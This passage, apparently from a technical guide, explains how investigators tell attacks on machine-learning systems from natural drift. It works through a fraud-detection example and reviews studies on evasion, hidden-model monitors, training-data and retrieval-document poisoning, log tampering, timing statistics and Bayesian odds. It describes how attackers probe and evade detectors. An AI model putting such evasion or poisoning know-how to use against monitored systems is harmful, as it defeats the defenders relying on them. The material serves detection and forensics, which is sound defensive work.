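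In security data, many inputs are hostile even when nobody is attacking the model. Kuppa and Le-Khac treat a newly discovered kind of malware as a new class of data, separate from drift that an adversary creates to fool the detector. Finding that all the flagged files are malicious therefore does not show that anyone attacked the model.

Examining flagged inputs by hand is also slow, so investigators need a way to choose which inputs to look at. Kuppa and Le-Khac estimate that, with more than a million samples of web data a day, labeling even 0.01% of them would take analysts eight hours of continuous work.

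### Inputs shaped by the deployed model

Evasion, unlike natural drift, depends on the model under attack. If the firm replaced its fraud model, criminals who had been evading the old one would have to change their payments, but customers in the new market would shop in the same way as before.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, built a detection method on this difference. They describe adversarial drift as changing only the malicious inputs, depending on the deployed model and lowering that model's performance. The fraud firm can check whether only the frauds have changed by comparing this month's honest payments with last month's. A failed feed distorts both honest payments and frauds, and a new market brings in honest customers as well as thieves, so both explanations become less likely if the honest payments look the same as before.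 But thieves who have moved from stolen cards to hijacked accounts for reasons unrelated to the firm's model also change only the frauds. To rule this out, the firm has to test whether the new frauds depend on its model.

Sethi and Kantardzic test for this with a second model that outsiders can never query. Their method works as follows.

1. Rank the features by how well each one separates honest from malicious cases. Deal them out in turn into two sets, so that both sets contain useful features.
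2. Train one model on each set. The public model makes all the decisions. The hidden model receives the same inputs, but nobody outside learns its answers.
3. Find out how often the two models normally disagree, and how much that rate varies, by training them on nine tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth, ten times over.
4. Keep a running rate of disagreement, D, as new inputs arrive.
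5. If D moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, label the next few hundred inputs. If accuracy has also fallen by more than three standard deviations, treat the drift as confirmed and retrain both models.

The running rate in step 4 is

D_t = λ × D_{t−1} + (1 − λ) × d_t

where d_t is 1 if the models disagree on input t and 0 if they agree, and λ is (N − 1)/N. With N = 500, the setting in their shorter tests, each new input moves the rate by at most 1/500, so a few odd inputs won't trigger the alarm but a steady run of them will.

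A small example shows why the public and hidden models should disagree about attack inputs. Suppose every honest input has two features that both equal 1, and every malicious input has two that both equal 0. If the public model uses both features, an attacker who experiments for long enough will produce inputs identical to honest ones. If it uses only the first, it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the attacker can't learn by experimenting that the second feature of honest inputs is 1. Some attack inputs will then have the wrong second feature, and the public model will accept them while the hidden model, which uses that feature, rejects them.

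*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) points out that a model which accepts only a narrow range of inputs is harder to evade, but that any successful attack has to fall within that range. Neither investigators nor a retrained model can then distinguish the attack inputs from legitimate traffic. A simpler model lets more attacks through, but they leave more traces for investigators to find.

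Sethi and Kantardzic tested the method on simulated attacks against four datasets. One was artificial, and the others covered phishing pages, mouse movements of humans and bots, and handwritten digits. Each stream had 20,000 inputs, and the attack began halfway through. On the phishing data, a model that never changed averaged 68.9% accuracy over the whole stream. One version of the hidden-model method reached 91.3% after labelling 2.5% of the inputs. A detector that received every correct label immediately did only slightly better, at 93.8%.

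The hidden model detected the attack on all four datasets. An earlier detector by the same two researchers, which counts the inputs that a model has low confidence in, missed it on all four because the simulated attackers sent inputs that the model accepted with high confidence. In longer streams with five attacks in a row, the earlier detector signalled two drifts on two of the datasets and none on the others. The version of the new method that divided the features into new sets after each attack signalled exactly five drifts every time, while the version that kept the original sets signalled between five and seven.

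These results are good, but they don't answer the fraud firm's question, because the method never had to tell an attack from natural drift. The simulation drew honest inputs from the same fixed pool throughout. Step 5 confirms an "adversarial" drift whenever disagreement is high and accuracy has fallen, but an ordinary fault can cause both. If most of the features from the failed feed belong to one of the two models, that model's answers will change and disagreement will jump. The new market could have the same effect if two features that used to go together, such as a customer's address and the country of the card, no longer do.

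Disagreement between models is more useful for choosing which inputs to examine. In one test, Sethi and Kantardzic made 5% of the stream malicious and allowed only 25 labels after an alarm. Of the inputs they labeled, 4% were malicious when they chose all 25 at random, compared with 48% when they took up to half from the inputs on which the models disagreed.

The fraud firm has no hidden model, but it can train one now, using data from before the fall and features that the deployed model doesn't use. It then runs the latest week's payments through both models and has reviewers examine the payments on which the models disagree. If most of these are honest payments from the new market, the disagreement comes from the business change. If most are frauds that the deployed model accepted and the new one rejects, evasion is much more likely but still not certain, because the new model may have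 better features for the kind of fraud that is now common. The firm should check this by comparing the two models on frauds from last month, before the campaign. If the new model already catches many of those that the deployed one missed, its success this week is only weak evidence of evasion.

Attackers' experiments also leave traces. In the simulations, the attackers sent trial inputs for a long period before the main attack, mixed in at a rate of 5%, and accuracy barely changed during that time. A performance chart would not reveal these inputs, but a log of individual inputs might. Kuppa and Le-Khac mention that an input altered to fool a model tends to lie closer to its original than to any other example. Investigators can therefore look for runs of payments that differ in only one or two details, where the model blocked the early ones and accepted a later one.

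Honest people leave such runs too. A customer whose payment fails will correct the address or try a smaller amount, and a firm's own testers send near-identical payments all day. The payments after the first success are more informative, because a customer normally stops once a payment has gone through. If dozens more follow with the same successful combination, from accounts with no history, it's hard to think of an innocent explanation other than a badly written program that keeps resending an order.

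### Coordination in the data a model learns from

Poisoning leaves traces in the training data, where investigators have to distinguish it from ordinary errors and from real change. Korycki and Krawczyk proposed a way to do this in 2020. Noise consists of wrong measurements or labels, with no pattern or purpose. Valid drift is a real change, which they expect to become increasingly common as new data arrive. Adversarial drift comes from records that somebody designed to do damage. They expect it to come and go and make up only a small part of the data.

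Poisoning can take two forms. In the instance-based form, the attacker scatters individual false records through the data. In the concept-based form, the false records make up a consistent but untrue pattern. A filter that looks for isolated odd records will miss the concept-based form, because each false record resembles many others.

Coordination is a clue, but innocent events can also differ from what Korycki and Krawczyk expect of valid drift. Weekend shopping comes and goes and makes up a minority of payments. A bulk upload from a new partner bank arrives suddenly, from a single source, and follows a consistent pattern. An innocent upload can even be consistently wrong. Suppose a clerk misunderstands a new code for disputed payments and marks a whole day's frauds as honest. The records share a source, a date and an error, as planted records would. The firm can discover that the labels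 are false by having someone else review the cases, but it has to investigate the clerk's actions to learn whether the error was deliberate.

The detector that Korycki and Krawczyk built uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of the data and tries to rebuild each new record from it. The error for a record compares its features x and its label y with the rebuilt versions x̃ and ỹ:

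error = √( Σ(x − x̃)² + Σ(y − ỹ)² )

The detector averages this error over batches of 25 to 100 records and calculates the trend from one batch to the next. A Granger causality test then checks whether the earlier trend helps to predict the later one. If it does, the data are developing as before. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift.

Two additions protect the detector against poisoned data. While it learns, it gives less weight to records with extreme errors, and it switches off input values that its built-in noise model classes as corrupted. These additions are meant to help it signal real change and ignore false records. That is useful for keeping a system running, but it gives an investigator little evidence, because the detector doesn't report that an attack has taken place or list the records it has discounted.

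Korycki and Krawczyk tested their detector against five established ones on twelve data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million records. For scattered poisoning, they gave 5% to 25% of the records a random wrong label. For consistent poisoning, they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 records each. Their detector had the best score on every stream under both forms. On a stream of network-intrusion records, it scored 0.83 against scattered poisoning, compared with 0.69 for the best competitor, and 0.76 against consistent poisoning, compared with 0.47. When only 5% to 30% of the records had labels, its score against consistent poisoning fell to 0.68 and the best competitor's fell to 0.28. Most of the detector's advantage came from the two protective additions. Against consistent poisoning on the same stream, it averaged 0.72 with them and 0.26 without them.

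The scores themselves are hard to interpret. Korycki and Krawczyk define their measure as the share of performance that a system loses under attack,

(M₀ − M_l) / M₀

where M₀ is performance on clean data and M_l is performance at poisoning level l. By that definition a low score is good, yet they treat high scores as good throughout. Their separate accuracy results favour the same detector, so the ranking is probably right, but the scores can't tell us how much accuracy survived.

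A more serious problem is that the scattered poison consists of random wrong labels, which are exactly what Korycki and Krawczyk define as noise. Half of the experiment therefore tested resistance to noise, though it was presented as a test of resistance to attack. The consistent patterns imitate an attack better, but they came from a data generator rather than an adversary with a goal. The experiments support the claim that a system can keep adapting while someone feeds it false data, but they don't show that an investigator could tell whether poison or real change caused a fall in performance.

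For the fraud firm, where the records came from is likely to be more informative than any drift score. If a suspicious group of records came through one account, one upload or one reviewer, the firm knows whom to ask about them. It should also check whether the records are similar for an innocent reason. For example, payments from one office building share an internet address, and customers who bought the same popular phone share a device type.

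### Tracing a wrong answer back to its data

Investigators can also start from a wrong answer and work back to the training records that produced it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) describes an early method for doing this. The method groups the records by their effect on the model's parameters, then makes the model "unlearn" a group to test whether the wrong answer depends on it. If it doesn't, the method rules out that group's records. It repeats this with smaller groups until only the records responsible for the wrong answer are left.

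The search begins with a wrong answer that investigators already believe an attack caused, so it can't establish that there was an attack. An ordinary mistake also depends on some part of the training data, and the same kind of search could lead to that part and make it look like an attacker's work. Suppose the fraud firm had labelled last month's undetected frauds as honest payments and retrained on them. A search that began with one of this week's missed frauds might well lead to those records, and removing them might well improve the model. The records would be a cause of the error, but the firm itself mislabelled them.

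When poisoned records are rare, even an accurate search can flag mostly clean ones. If 1,000 of a million training records are poisoned, a method that flags 95% of the poisoned records and only 1% of the others will flag 950 poisoned records and 9,990 clean ones. Fewer than one flagged record in eleven is poisoned, and the firm would still have to examine where each flagged record came from.

Replaying this week's frauds through last month's version and the current one can make the whole search unnecessary. If the results are equal, nothing that entered the training data between the two versions caused the fall. Poison from before last month could still be in both versions, but then the inputs must have changed to make it matter now.

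Tracing a wrong answer to its source is easier in systems that look up documents before they answer, if the operator logs which documents the system retrieved for each question. Investigators take a question that got a wrong answer, remove one retrieved document and ask again several times, since answers vary by chance. If the error disappears, that document contributed to it. If several documents make the same false claim, removing any one of them may change nothing, so investigators should also remove documents in groups.

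Investigators eventually find a document that appears to make a false or misleading claim. An attacker may have planted it, but it may also be an outdated price list, a joke, an honest mistake, or even an accurate page that the model misread. To decide between these, they need to know who added the document and when, and whether the same person added others with the same claim. On the open web, they may never find this out.

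### Records that ought to agree

An intruder who changes data inside a system may create a mismatch between two records of the same event. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, look for such mismatches in power systems with many small sources, such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries. Central software reads measurements from the equipment and sends it commands. Faults can easily go unnoticed. In weak sunlight, for instance, a short circuit between solar cables may produce too little current to melt the protective fuse. An operator who then sees strange behaviour has to decide whether the equipment is broken or someone is interfering with it.

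Their approach relies on the system recording each measurement three times, in the data file from the measuring device, in the network packet that carried it and in the log of the software that received it.

The first stage produces a dependency graph, a map of how values flow through the software. Each arrow leads from one value to another that depends on it. A program starts from the variables that hold the measurements mentioned in the incident report, then traces backwards to the points where the data came in and forwards to the commands that went out. In the test system the graph had 57 nodes, and removing the less important ones reduced it to 41. A human analyst then selects the paths that fit the events recorded during the incident.

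In the second stage, software matches the records against thirteen patterns. Eight of them combine three comparisons: whether the device and the packet agree, whether the packet and the log agree, and whether the value is unusual compared with a histogram of normal values. The other five describe what happens to each value inside the program, particularly whether it changed as expected from the values before it. The analyst considers all the matches and decides on the cause.

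Ahsan and colleagues looked for such traces in five invented incidents. They examined the angle and magnitude of an electrical measurement in each, and the magnitude was usually more revealing.

| Case | True cause | Contents of the records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equipment fault | The same magnitude, 1,972,301.79, in all three records and far outside the normal range | Equipment fault |
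| 2 | Attacker injected false data | 1,156,739.528 at the device, but 1,430,307.59 in the packet and the log | False data |
| 3 | Attacker corrupted the program's memory | Normal measurements, then an unexpected value for reactive power inside the program | Corrupted memory |
| 4 | Attacker corrupted the program's memory | A moderately unusual measurement in all three records, then an unexpected value for active power inside the program | Corrupted memory |
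| 5 | Equipment fault, while an attacker slightly altered a packet | 1,972,301.79 at the device, but 1,896,739.424 in the packet and the log | False data, which is wrong |

Case 4 is a good reason to follow values through the program. An analyst who looked only at the three records would have seen that they agreed and were slightly abnormal, as in case 1, and might have blamed the equipment.

In case 5 the equipment was faulty, and the device recorded the same abnormal magnitude as in case 1. But the attacker's small change meant that the records no longer agreed, so they matched the pattern for false data instead of the pattern for a fault. The analyst correctly concluded that there had been an attack but wrongly blamed it for the failure. The method couldn't report both a fault and an attack because it looks for a single root cause. An investigator can avoid this mistake by checking the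 device's own reading separately. If that reading was abnormal before anyone altered the packet, something was wrong with the equipment, whatever happened to the data afterwards.

We can't tell how often the method is right from five cases that Ahsan and colleagues constructed themselves. They took the normal values from real logs but wrote the events by hand, and they had no comparable method to measure theirs against. Two important steps also depend on the analyst's experience. The researchers plan a larger test with an industrial partner, from which they could calculate error rates.

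The patterns have innocent explanations that the five cases leave out. Two records of one measurement can differ because the systems round numbers differently, use different units or read the device a second apart. A software bug or a faulty memory chip can corrupt a value inside a program. The compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, for example, sometimes made the calculation go wrong even though the inputs were correct. None of the five cases involves a software bug, so the method might well report one as an attack on memory. An attack can also look like an equipment fault, because someone who tampers with the measuring device itself could make all three records agree on a false value.

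The fraud firm can make the same kind of comparison of the payment data the website sent, the values the model received and the decision it made. If the website sent a customer's full history and the model received a row of zeros, the problem arose between the two, and the failed feed is the likely cause. If the model received the right values but the logged decision differs from the one the same model makes when the firm replays those values, the firm should look for a bug or for tampering with the live system.

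If the website's records, the model's inputs and the decision log all agree, that is evidence against tampering but hardly any evidence against the evasion campaign. The criminals entered their payments at the checkout like everyone else, so all three would accurately record a fraud that the model accepted. To find evasion, the firm has to study the payments and how they relate to the model. To rule out tampering, it also needs a copy of the logs on a separate system, because an intruder who could change the data may also have been able to change the logs.

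## Comparing the timing of the attack and the fall

An attack cannot cause a fall in performance that began before the attack did. Comparing dates can therefore rule out an attack as the cause with little work, even when the traces in the inputs and logs are ambiguous. A fall that follows an attack is weaker evidence that the attack caused it, because in a busy system something else has usually happened at about the same time.

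### Dating the start of the fall

An alarm rarely goes off on the day performance began to fall. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) points out that an alarm means only that something may have changed earlier. Finding the date of the change takes a separate calculation, called change-point estimation. The simplest version tries every possible date, compares the records before it with the records after it, and picks the date where the two groups differ most.

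The change-point models that Ackerman and colleagues used work this way, and they give the date of the alarm separately from the likely date of the change. The researchers applied them to a model's confidence in its predictions, which is available immediately and needs no labels. But monitoring confidence can fail to detect evasion, as it did in Sethi and Kantardzic's simulated attacks, so the fraud firm should estimate when the catch rate itself fell.

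The precision of the date depends on the size of the fall and the number of cases. If the catch rate drops from p to q, each new fraud adds on average this much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that the rate has changed:

q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

For a drop from 90% to 78%, each fraud adds an average of about 0.062 to the natural log of the likelihood ratio between the new rate and the old one. The firm sees about 143 web frauds a day, so one day adds about 8.8, which means a typical day's results are several thousand times more probable at the new rate than at the old one. The firm could date such a drop to within a day or so. For a drop from 90% to 87%, each fraud adds an average of only 0.0046, and the firm would need almost two weeks of data to gather the same evidence. Because the fall has at least three possible causes, it may have come in several small steps,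 each harder to date than a single drop of 12 points.

Investigators should therefore report the date as an interval. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, show how to calculate one after an alarm without knowing what the data looked like before or after the change. If a candidate date t is too early, the records from t onwards are a mixture of old and new. If it is too late, the records before t are a mixture. The method gives each record a score and ranks it among the others seen so far in the same stretch. In an unmixed stretch the rank, rescaled to a number p between 0 and 1, is equally likely to fall anywhere. The method multiplies together the values of

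1 + λ × (p − 0.5)

for successive records, choosing λ from the earlier ranks so that the product grows if the ranks lean to one side. It discards the date t if the product ever exceeds 1/(α × r), where α is the accepted risk of error and r is the probability that the alarm would have stayed silent until t if nothing had changed. It runs the same test backwards from t and keeps the dates that survive both.

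In one experiment, a stream of handwritten digits switched from 3s to 7s at the 400th image, and the 90% interval for the switch ran from 395 to 400. When 20% of the images on each side of the switch were the other digit, the interval widened to 396 to 407. In another experiment, red wines replaced white ones from the 400th bottle, and the method gave 90% confidence that the first 386 were white. With a limit like this, the fraud firm would know which weeks it can safely use as its "before" period.

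The guarantee holds only if something changed before the alarm and the order of the records within each period doesn't matter. The second condition is doubtful for payments, since weekends differ from weekdays. The firm can reduce this problem by comparing Mondays with Mondays and by adjusting for the mix of customers first.

Late labels make the fall appear to start later than it did. Suppose the firm's alarm goes off when the measured catch rate drops below 85%, and in one week the model caught 780 frauds and missed 220. The measured rate for that week drops below 85% only after cardholders have reported about 138 of the missed frauds, because 780 / (780 + 138) ≈ 0.85, and that might take several weeks. Besides giving every week the same time for labels to arrive, the firm should date each fraud by the day of the payment, not the day of the dispute.

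Weekly averages make a sudden fall look gradual. If the rate drops from 90% to 78% on a Thursday morning, that week contains three days at 90% and four at 78%, and its average is about 83%. The chart then shows 90, 83 and 78, as if performance had slipped over a fortnight. Daily figures avoid this problem. If the firm has only weekly figures, it can still estimate when the drop happened. In this example, the average fell by 7 of the eventual 12 points that week, so the new rate applied for about 7/12 of the week, or four days. This estimate could be off by roughly a day and a half either way because of chance, and it assumes a single sudden drop.

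It also helps to know which inputs changed. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2020) presents a method for finding both when a shift happened and which sensors were responsible. The simulated attacker replaces a sensor's readings with plausible ones, for example by replaying an earlier day. Each compromised sensor looks normal on its own, but its readings no longer fit those of its neighbours, so the method tests whether each sensor still relates to the others as it used to. The attacker controlled three of 25 sensors, and the researchers ran the test every 50 readings on a sliding window of the latest 200 to 1,000 readings.

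The average delay before the first alarm ranged from zero to 3.3 steps (about 167 readings). Longer windows found more of the compromised sensors but raised more false alarms. In a network where every sensor depended on all the others, lengthening the window from 200 to 1,000 readings raised the share of compromised sensors found from 21% to 76% but lowered the share of alarms that were correct from 87% to 60%.

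The method did much worse on real data in their original time order. On household energy use, gas sensors and deaths from COVID-19, the basic version raised an alarm every time, with or without an attack, because the data were always changing. A version that allowed for natural change missed 91% of the attacks on the energy data, 98% on the gas data and all of them on the COVID-19 data. After the researchers shuffled the data, which removed the natural change, the same version caught between 83% and 100% of the attacks. Kulinski and colleagues conclude that it is sometimes impossible to tell benign shifts from hostile ones without further assumptions.

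The start of the attack also needs an interval. The earliest payment the fraud firm can link to the campaign shows only that the campaign had begun by then. Attackers may have sent trial payments for weeks before that, and a detector installed in March would have missed any attacks in February.

### The delay each attack predicts

Different attacks should lower performance after different delays.

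| Attack | When the fall should begin | What should happen after the attack stops |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | As soon as the attack inputs arrive | Performance recovers at once |
| Poisoned training data | When the first model trained on the data goes into service | The fall lasts until the operator retrains on clean data or restores an older model |
| Poisoned documents | When the system starts retrieving them, and only for questions that retrieve them | The fall lasts until someone removes the documents and any stored copies |
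| Altered weights or instructions | When the altered version goes live | The fall lasts until the operator restores the original |
| Overload | When demand exceeds capacity | Performance recovers once the backlog clears |

The dates for the table come from the change log. If the fraud firm retrains on the first of each month, training records poisoned on the 10th cannot explain a fall on the 15th. Evasion could explain it, and could also cause a second fall on the first of the next month if the firm has labelled the undetected frauds as honest and retrained on them.

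Investigators should write down the expected delay before they look at the performance data, because otherwise almost any gap will seem to fit. They could explain a three-week delay as the time poisoned data needed to build up, or the lack of a delay as a sign of an evasion attack. Suppose a firm records ten notable events a year, such as releases, outages and campaigns, and accepts any delay of up to four weeks. If the events are scattered at random, an unrelated fall has a 1 − (48/52)¹⁰ ≈ 55% chance of starting within four weeks after at least one of them. If the firm instead names one campaign beforehand and predicts a fall in the same week, the chance of an accidental match is about one in 52, or 2%.

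Even a correct prediction may fit more than one cause. Suppose the fraud firm dates the steepest part of its fall to between the 9th and the 13th. The feed failed on the 10th, and the earliest payment linked to the campaign is from the 12th. Both should affect performance immediately and both dates lie in the interval, so the firm cannot distinguish between them by timing. If the interval had ended on the 11th, the campaign could still have made the fall worse but could not have started it, unless it had begun before its earliest known payment.

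Investigators can also compare when the attack ends with when performance recovers. Suppose the campaign stops on the 20th, while the feed is still down and the new market is still open. If the catch rate rises that day, neither the feed nor the new market explains the rise. If the rate stays the same, evasion is unlikely to have caused much of the fall. A campaign that starts and stops several times provides better evidence, because investigators can check each time whether the catch rate falls when it starts and rises when it stops.

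The firm can easily spoil this evidence by repairing the feed and blocking the criminals' accounts on the same day. Waiting a day or two between the two steps would separate their effects, but it would leave a known problem in place for longer. Criminals also give up when their frauds stop working. If they stopped because the repaired feed helped the model catch them, the model's recovery came first and caused the campaign to end.

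### Attack-to-drift correlation

Investigators with a long record of attacks may be tempted to summarise the timing in a single number. Attack-to-drift correlation means the correlation, at a chosen lag, between a series of attack counts and a series of drift or error scores:

r(k) = correlation between A_t and D_{t+k}

Here A_t is the number of attacks in week t, D_{t+k} is the drift or error score k weeks later, and a positive k means the attacks came first. The set of these values, one for each lag k, is the cross-correlation of the two series.

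No standard definition of attack-to-drift correlation appears to exist. NIST's project description *Modeling and Security Analysis of Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* says that existing frameworks for tracing cause and effect in security do not adequately handle attacks on machine learning. Anyone who quotes such a correlation should therefore say what counted as an attack, which score measured the drift, how long each period was, and which lag they chose and why. The choice of score can change the result because evasion can raise the error rate while hardly changing a score for unusual inputs.

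### Ageing malware detectors

The closest published work, *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), examines the slightly different question of whether Android malware detectors become easier to attack as they age. The researchers created the attacks themselves instead of using a series of real ones. They measured drift by the number of years between the apps a detector was trained on and the apps it was tested on.

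The apps date from 2008 to 2020. The researchers used records of 36,755 harmless and 41,382 malicious apps running on real phones, and a similar set from an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. Static features describe what an app declares, such as the permissions it asks for, and dynamic features count the system calls it makes while running. The researchers trained seven kinds of detector on one year's apps and tested them on later years' apps, either without updates or after retraining on all the data so far. To attack the detectors, they found small changes to the features that fooled a simple substitute model, then tested the real detectors on features changed in the same way. A second attack method had almost no effect, because the step that kept the feature values valid undid most of its changes.

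Three measures compare each later year with the year of training:

- RobustDrop is accuracy on attacked apps from the training year minus accuracy on attacked apps from the later year.
- The change in attack success is the rise in the share of correct verdicts that the attack reverses.
- The amplification factor is the attack's success rate in the later year divided by its success rate in the training year.

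Without updates, RobustDrop grew with the number of years, with a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.76 depending on the features and the device.

The correlation is probably mostly not evidence that drift makes attacks more effective. On dynamic features from the emulator, the attack reversed only 0.3% of correct verdicts, yet the correlation was 0.68. Accuracy on attacked apps fell over the years mainly because accuracy on all apps fell. On static features, the attack reversed about a fifth of correct verdicts, but the median amplification factor was almost exactly 1, so the typical attack succeeded about as often on later apps as on apps from the training year. In some cases, especially for detectors trained on the earliest years, accuracy under attack did fall faster than ordinary accuracy, so drift may have a real but inconsistent effect.

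The correlations also rest on little data. Their p-values, from 0.003 to 0.046, match what about 13 points would give, and neighbouring points share many of the same detectors and apps. The researchers claim only an association. They also changed lists of features instead of building working malicious apps.

Retraining helped only with static features. It reduced the average RobustDrop from 10.5 points to 3.6 on the emulator and from 9.6 to 1.4 on phones. With dynamic features, the average RobustDrop rose from 18.0 points to 22.7 on the emulator and from 16.9 to 18.7 on phones, although the study's summary says that retraining reduces it.

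As a model ages, it gets worse at handling both attacks and ordinary cases. The fraud firm could therefore see attacks succeed more often each month even if the attackers haven't become more skilled or damaged the model.

### Why 52 weeks may count as 11

The most common error in correlating attacks with a fall in performance is to treat every week as independent evidence. Attack counts and error rates both change slowly, so one bad week usually follows another, a pattern statisticians call autocorrelation. If two unrelated series each rise and fall a few times a year, they will often rise together for a couple of months by chance, and those eight or nine weeks will look like separate pieces of evidence that the two are linked.

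Suppose a firm has 52 weeks of data, a correlation of 0.5 between attacks and errors, and a correlation of 0.8 between each week and the next in both series. The usual test calculates

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²) = 0.5 × √50 / √0.75 ≈ 4.1

A value above about 2 would normally count as significant, so 4.1 looks conclusive. But the test assumes 52 independent weeks. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, give a correction that the statistician Bartlett published in 1935, where a and b are the week-to-week correlations of the two series:

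effective n = n × (1 − a × b) / (1 + a × b) = 52 × (1 − 0.64) / (1 + 0.64) ≈ 11.4

With about 11 weeks instead of 52, t falls to about 1.8. The threshold for a sample that small is about 2.2, so the correlation is no longer significant.

The correction depends on an estimate of the week-to-week correlation. With only a year of data, a correlation estimated at 0.8 could easily be 0.7 or 0.9, which would change the conclusion.

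| Week-to-week correlation in both series | Effective number of weeks | t for a correlation of 0.5 | t needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 11.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Bartlett's formula also assumes that each week depends directly only on the week before, and that the two series are otherwise unrelated.

The uncorrected test can fail badly on real measurements. Afyouni and colleagues compared activity in one region of one person's brain with activity in 114 regions of another person's brain, recorded separately. Because the recordings were unrelated, about 5% of the correlations should have looked significant by chance. The uncorrected test marked about 35% as significant. Their correction, which is more general than Bartlett's, reduced this to 2.6%.

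Shuffling the weeks of one series many times and counting how often it correlates as strongly as the real one is not a valid test, as Yuan and Shou (2024) explain in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*. Shuffling destroys the autocorrelation, so the shuffled correlations come out too weak and the real one looks exceptional. Yuan and Shou instead cut r periods from both ends of one series and compare what is left with the other series at every shift from −r to r. They then count the shifts, B, at which the correlation is at least as strong as with no shift. B/(r + 1) works like a p-value if the shifted series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same throughout.

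The test needs more data than most investigators have. B is at least 1, so a result of 0.05 requires r to be at least 19, and cutting 19 weeks from each end of a 52-week series leaves only 14 weeks. Simulation is more practical for a single year of data. The climate study *Tropical volcanoes synchronize eastern Canada with Northern Hemisphere millennial temperature variability* generated 1,000 random series for each real one, with the same correlation from one step to the next, and checked how often unrelated random series matched as well as the real ones did.

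No correction helps if there was only one event. Suppose a firm had no attacks and few errors for 26 weeks, then many attacks and many errors for the next 26. The correlation would be close to 1, but only because both rose in the same week. The fraud firm is in roughly this position, with one campaign and one fall, so a correlation would add little to what it already knows from the two dates.

### Trying many lags

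Investigators who don't know the delay often calculate the correlation at many lags and report the strongest. With 13 independent lags, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49

or 49%. The correlations at neighbouring lags of a slow-moving series resemble each other, so the real figure is usually lower, but it is still well above 5%. Software makes the mistake easy. According to *Potential for early warning of viral influenza activity in the community*, a study of hospital emergency departments, the R statistics program automatically tries between 20 and 30 lags.

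Investigators can avoid this problem by choosing the lag based on the type of attack. The lag should be zero for evasion, and the retraining schedule determines it for poisoned training data. If investigators have to try 13 lags, they can require a p-value below 0.05/13, or about 0.004, for each. That keeps the overall risk of a false positive at or below 5%, provided they have also corrected for autocorrelation.

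### Other ways the correlation misleads

A correlation that remains after these corrections still doesn't show that the attacks caused the errors. Yuan and Shou cite the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two variables are statistically dependent, one causes the other or they share a cause.

Before Christmas, thieves try more stolen cards because shops are busy, and honest people send expensive gifts to addresses they have never used. The season is a confounder because it increases both the number of attacks and the number of honest payments that the fraud-detection model wrongly blocks, even if the model stops every thief. Comparing December with the previous December removes some of the seasonal effect, and so does checking whether errors rose equally in traffic that the attack couldn't reach.

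Errors can also lead to more attacks. Suppose the feed fails in week 10 and the model starts missing frauds. Criminals notice in week 11 and tell others, and by week 12 the attack count has doubled while the feed is still down. Errors and attacks are high in the same weeks, although the errors came first. *Cross-lags and the unbiased estimation of life-history and demographic parameters*, a paper on animal populations, describes the general problem, in which a supposed cause depends on the earlier value of its supposed effect. This problem is likely to be common in security, where *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) describes drift as part of an arms race between attackers and defenders. It can help to check whether errors predict later attacks better than attacks predict later errors, but slow-moving series correlate in both directions. The exact dates on which the feed failed and the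 attacks increased are usually better evidence.

Drift can raise the reported attack count. Suppose a firm faces 50 real attacks a week, and its attack detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of unfamiliar honest payments. Before the new market opened, there were 2,000 such payments a week, so the detector reported 70 attacks. Afterwards there are 10,000, and it reports 150. The number of real attacks hasn't changed, but the reported count has more than doubled in the same week that the model began to struggle with new customers. The firm should count only attacks that it has confirmed by other means, such as linking the accounts behind them.

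### Why the squared correlation is not the attack share

The squared correlation between attacks and performance measures how closely their weekly ups and downs match. It doesn't measure how far performance has fallen from its earlier level. A correlation of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that attacks caused 25% of the fall, although people often read the squared correlation as the share of an effect that a cause explains.

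Suppose a broken feed lowers a catch rate from 90% to 80% for ten weeks. The number of attacks per week varies between 0 and 100 over that period, and each attack lowers that week's rate by a further 0.01 percentage points, so the rate varies between 80% and 79%. The squared correlation between weekly attacks and the catch rate is 1, but in the worst week the attacks account for only 1 of the 11 points lost, an attack share of about 9%.

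The correlation can also understate the effect of attacks by just as much. If criminals send exactly 100 evasive frauds every week and lower the catch rate by five points every week, the correlation cannot be calculated because the attack count never varies. If the count varies by one or two, the correlation will probably be close to zero, because other causes produce nearly all the weekly ups and downs. In either case, the attacks could still be responsible for the whole fall.

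## Working out how probable an attack is

A single piece of evidence, such as a trace or a date, rarely settles whether an attack contributed to a fall in performance. Investigators usually have several, each of which fits an attack somewhat better or worse than it fits the ordinary causes. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine them. Investigators start with a prior, the probability of an attack before considering the evidence of the case, and adjust it for each piece of evidence.

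### Bayes' rule in odds form

The calculation is easiest with odds. If attacks contributed to 5% of a firm's past falls in performance, there was one such fall for every 19 others, and the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 19. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable it is if there was an attack than if there was none. The rule is

odds after the evidence = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

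Go back to the first morning of the fraud firm's investigation, before anyone had found the broken feed or linked the 100 frauds to a campaign. The staff know that somebody sent probing queries, trial payments that differ in only a detail or two, just before the fall. They also know that the firm had not released any new software recently. Suppose probing queries precede 60% of falls that involve an attack and 5% of other falls, a ratio of 12. The absence of a recent release is less informative. It occurs in 70% of attack cases and 30% of others, a ratio of 2.33. Then

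(1/19) × 12 × 2.33 ≈ 1.47

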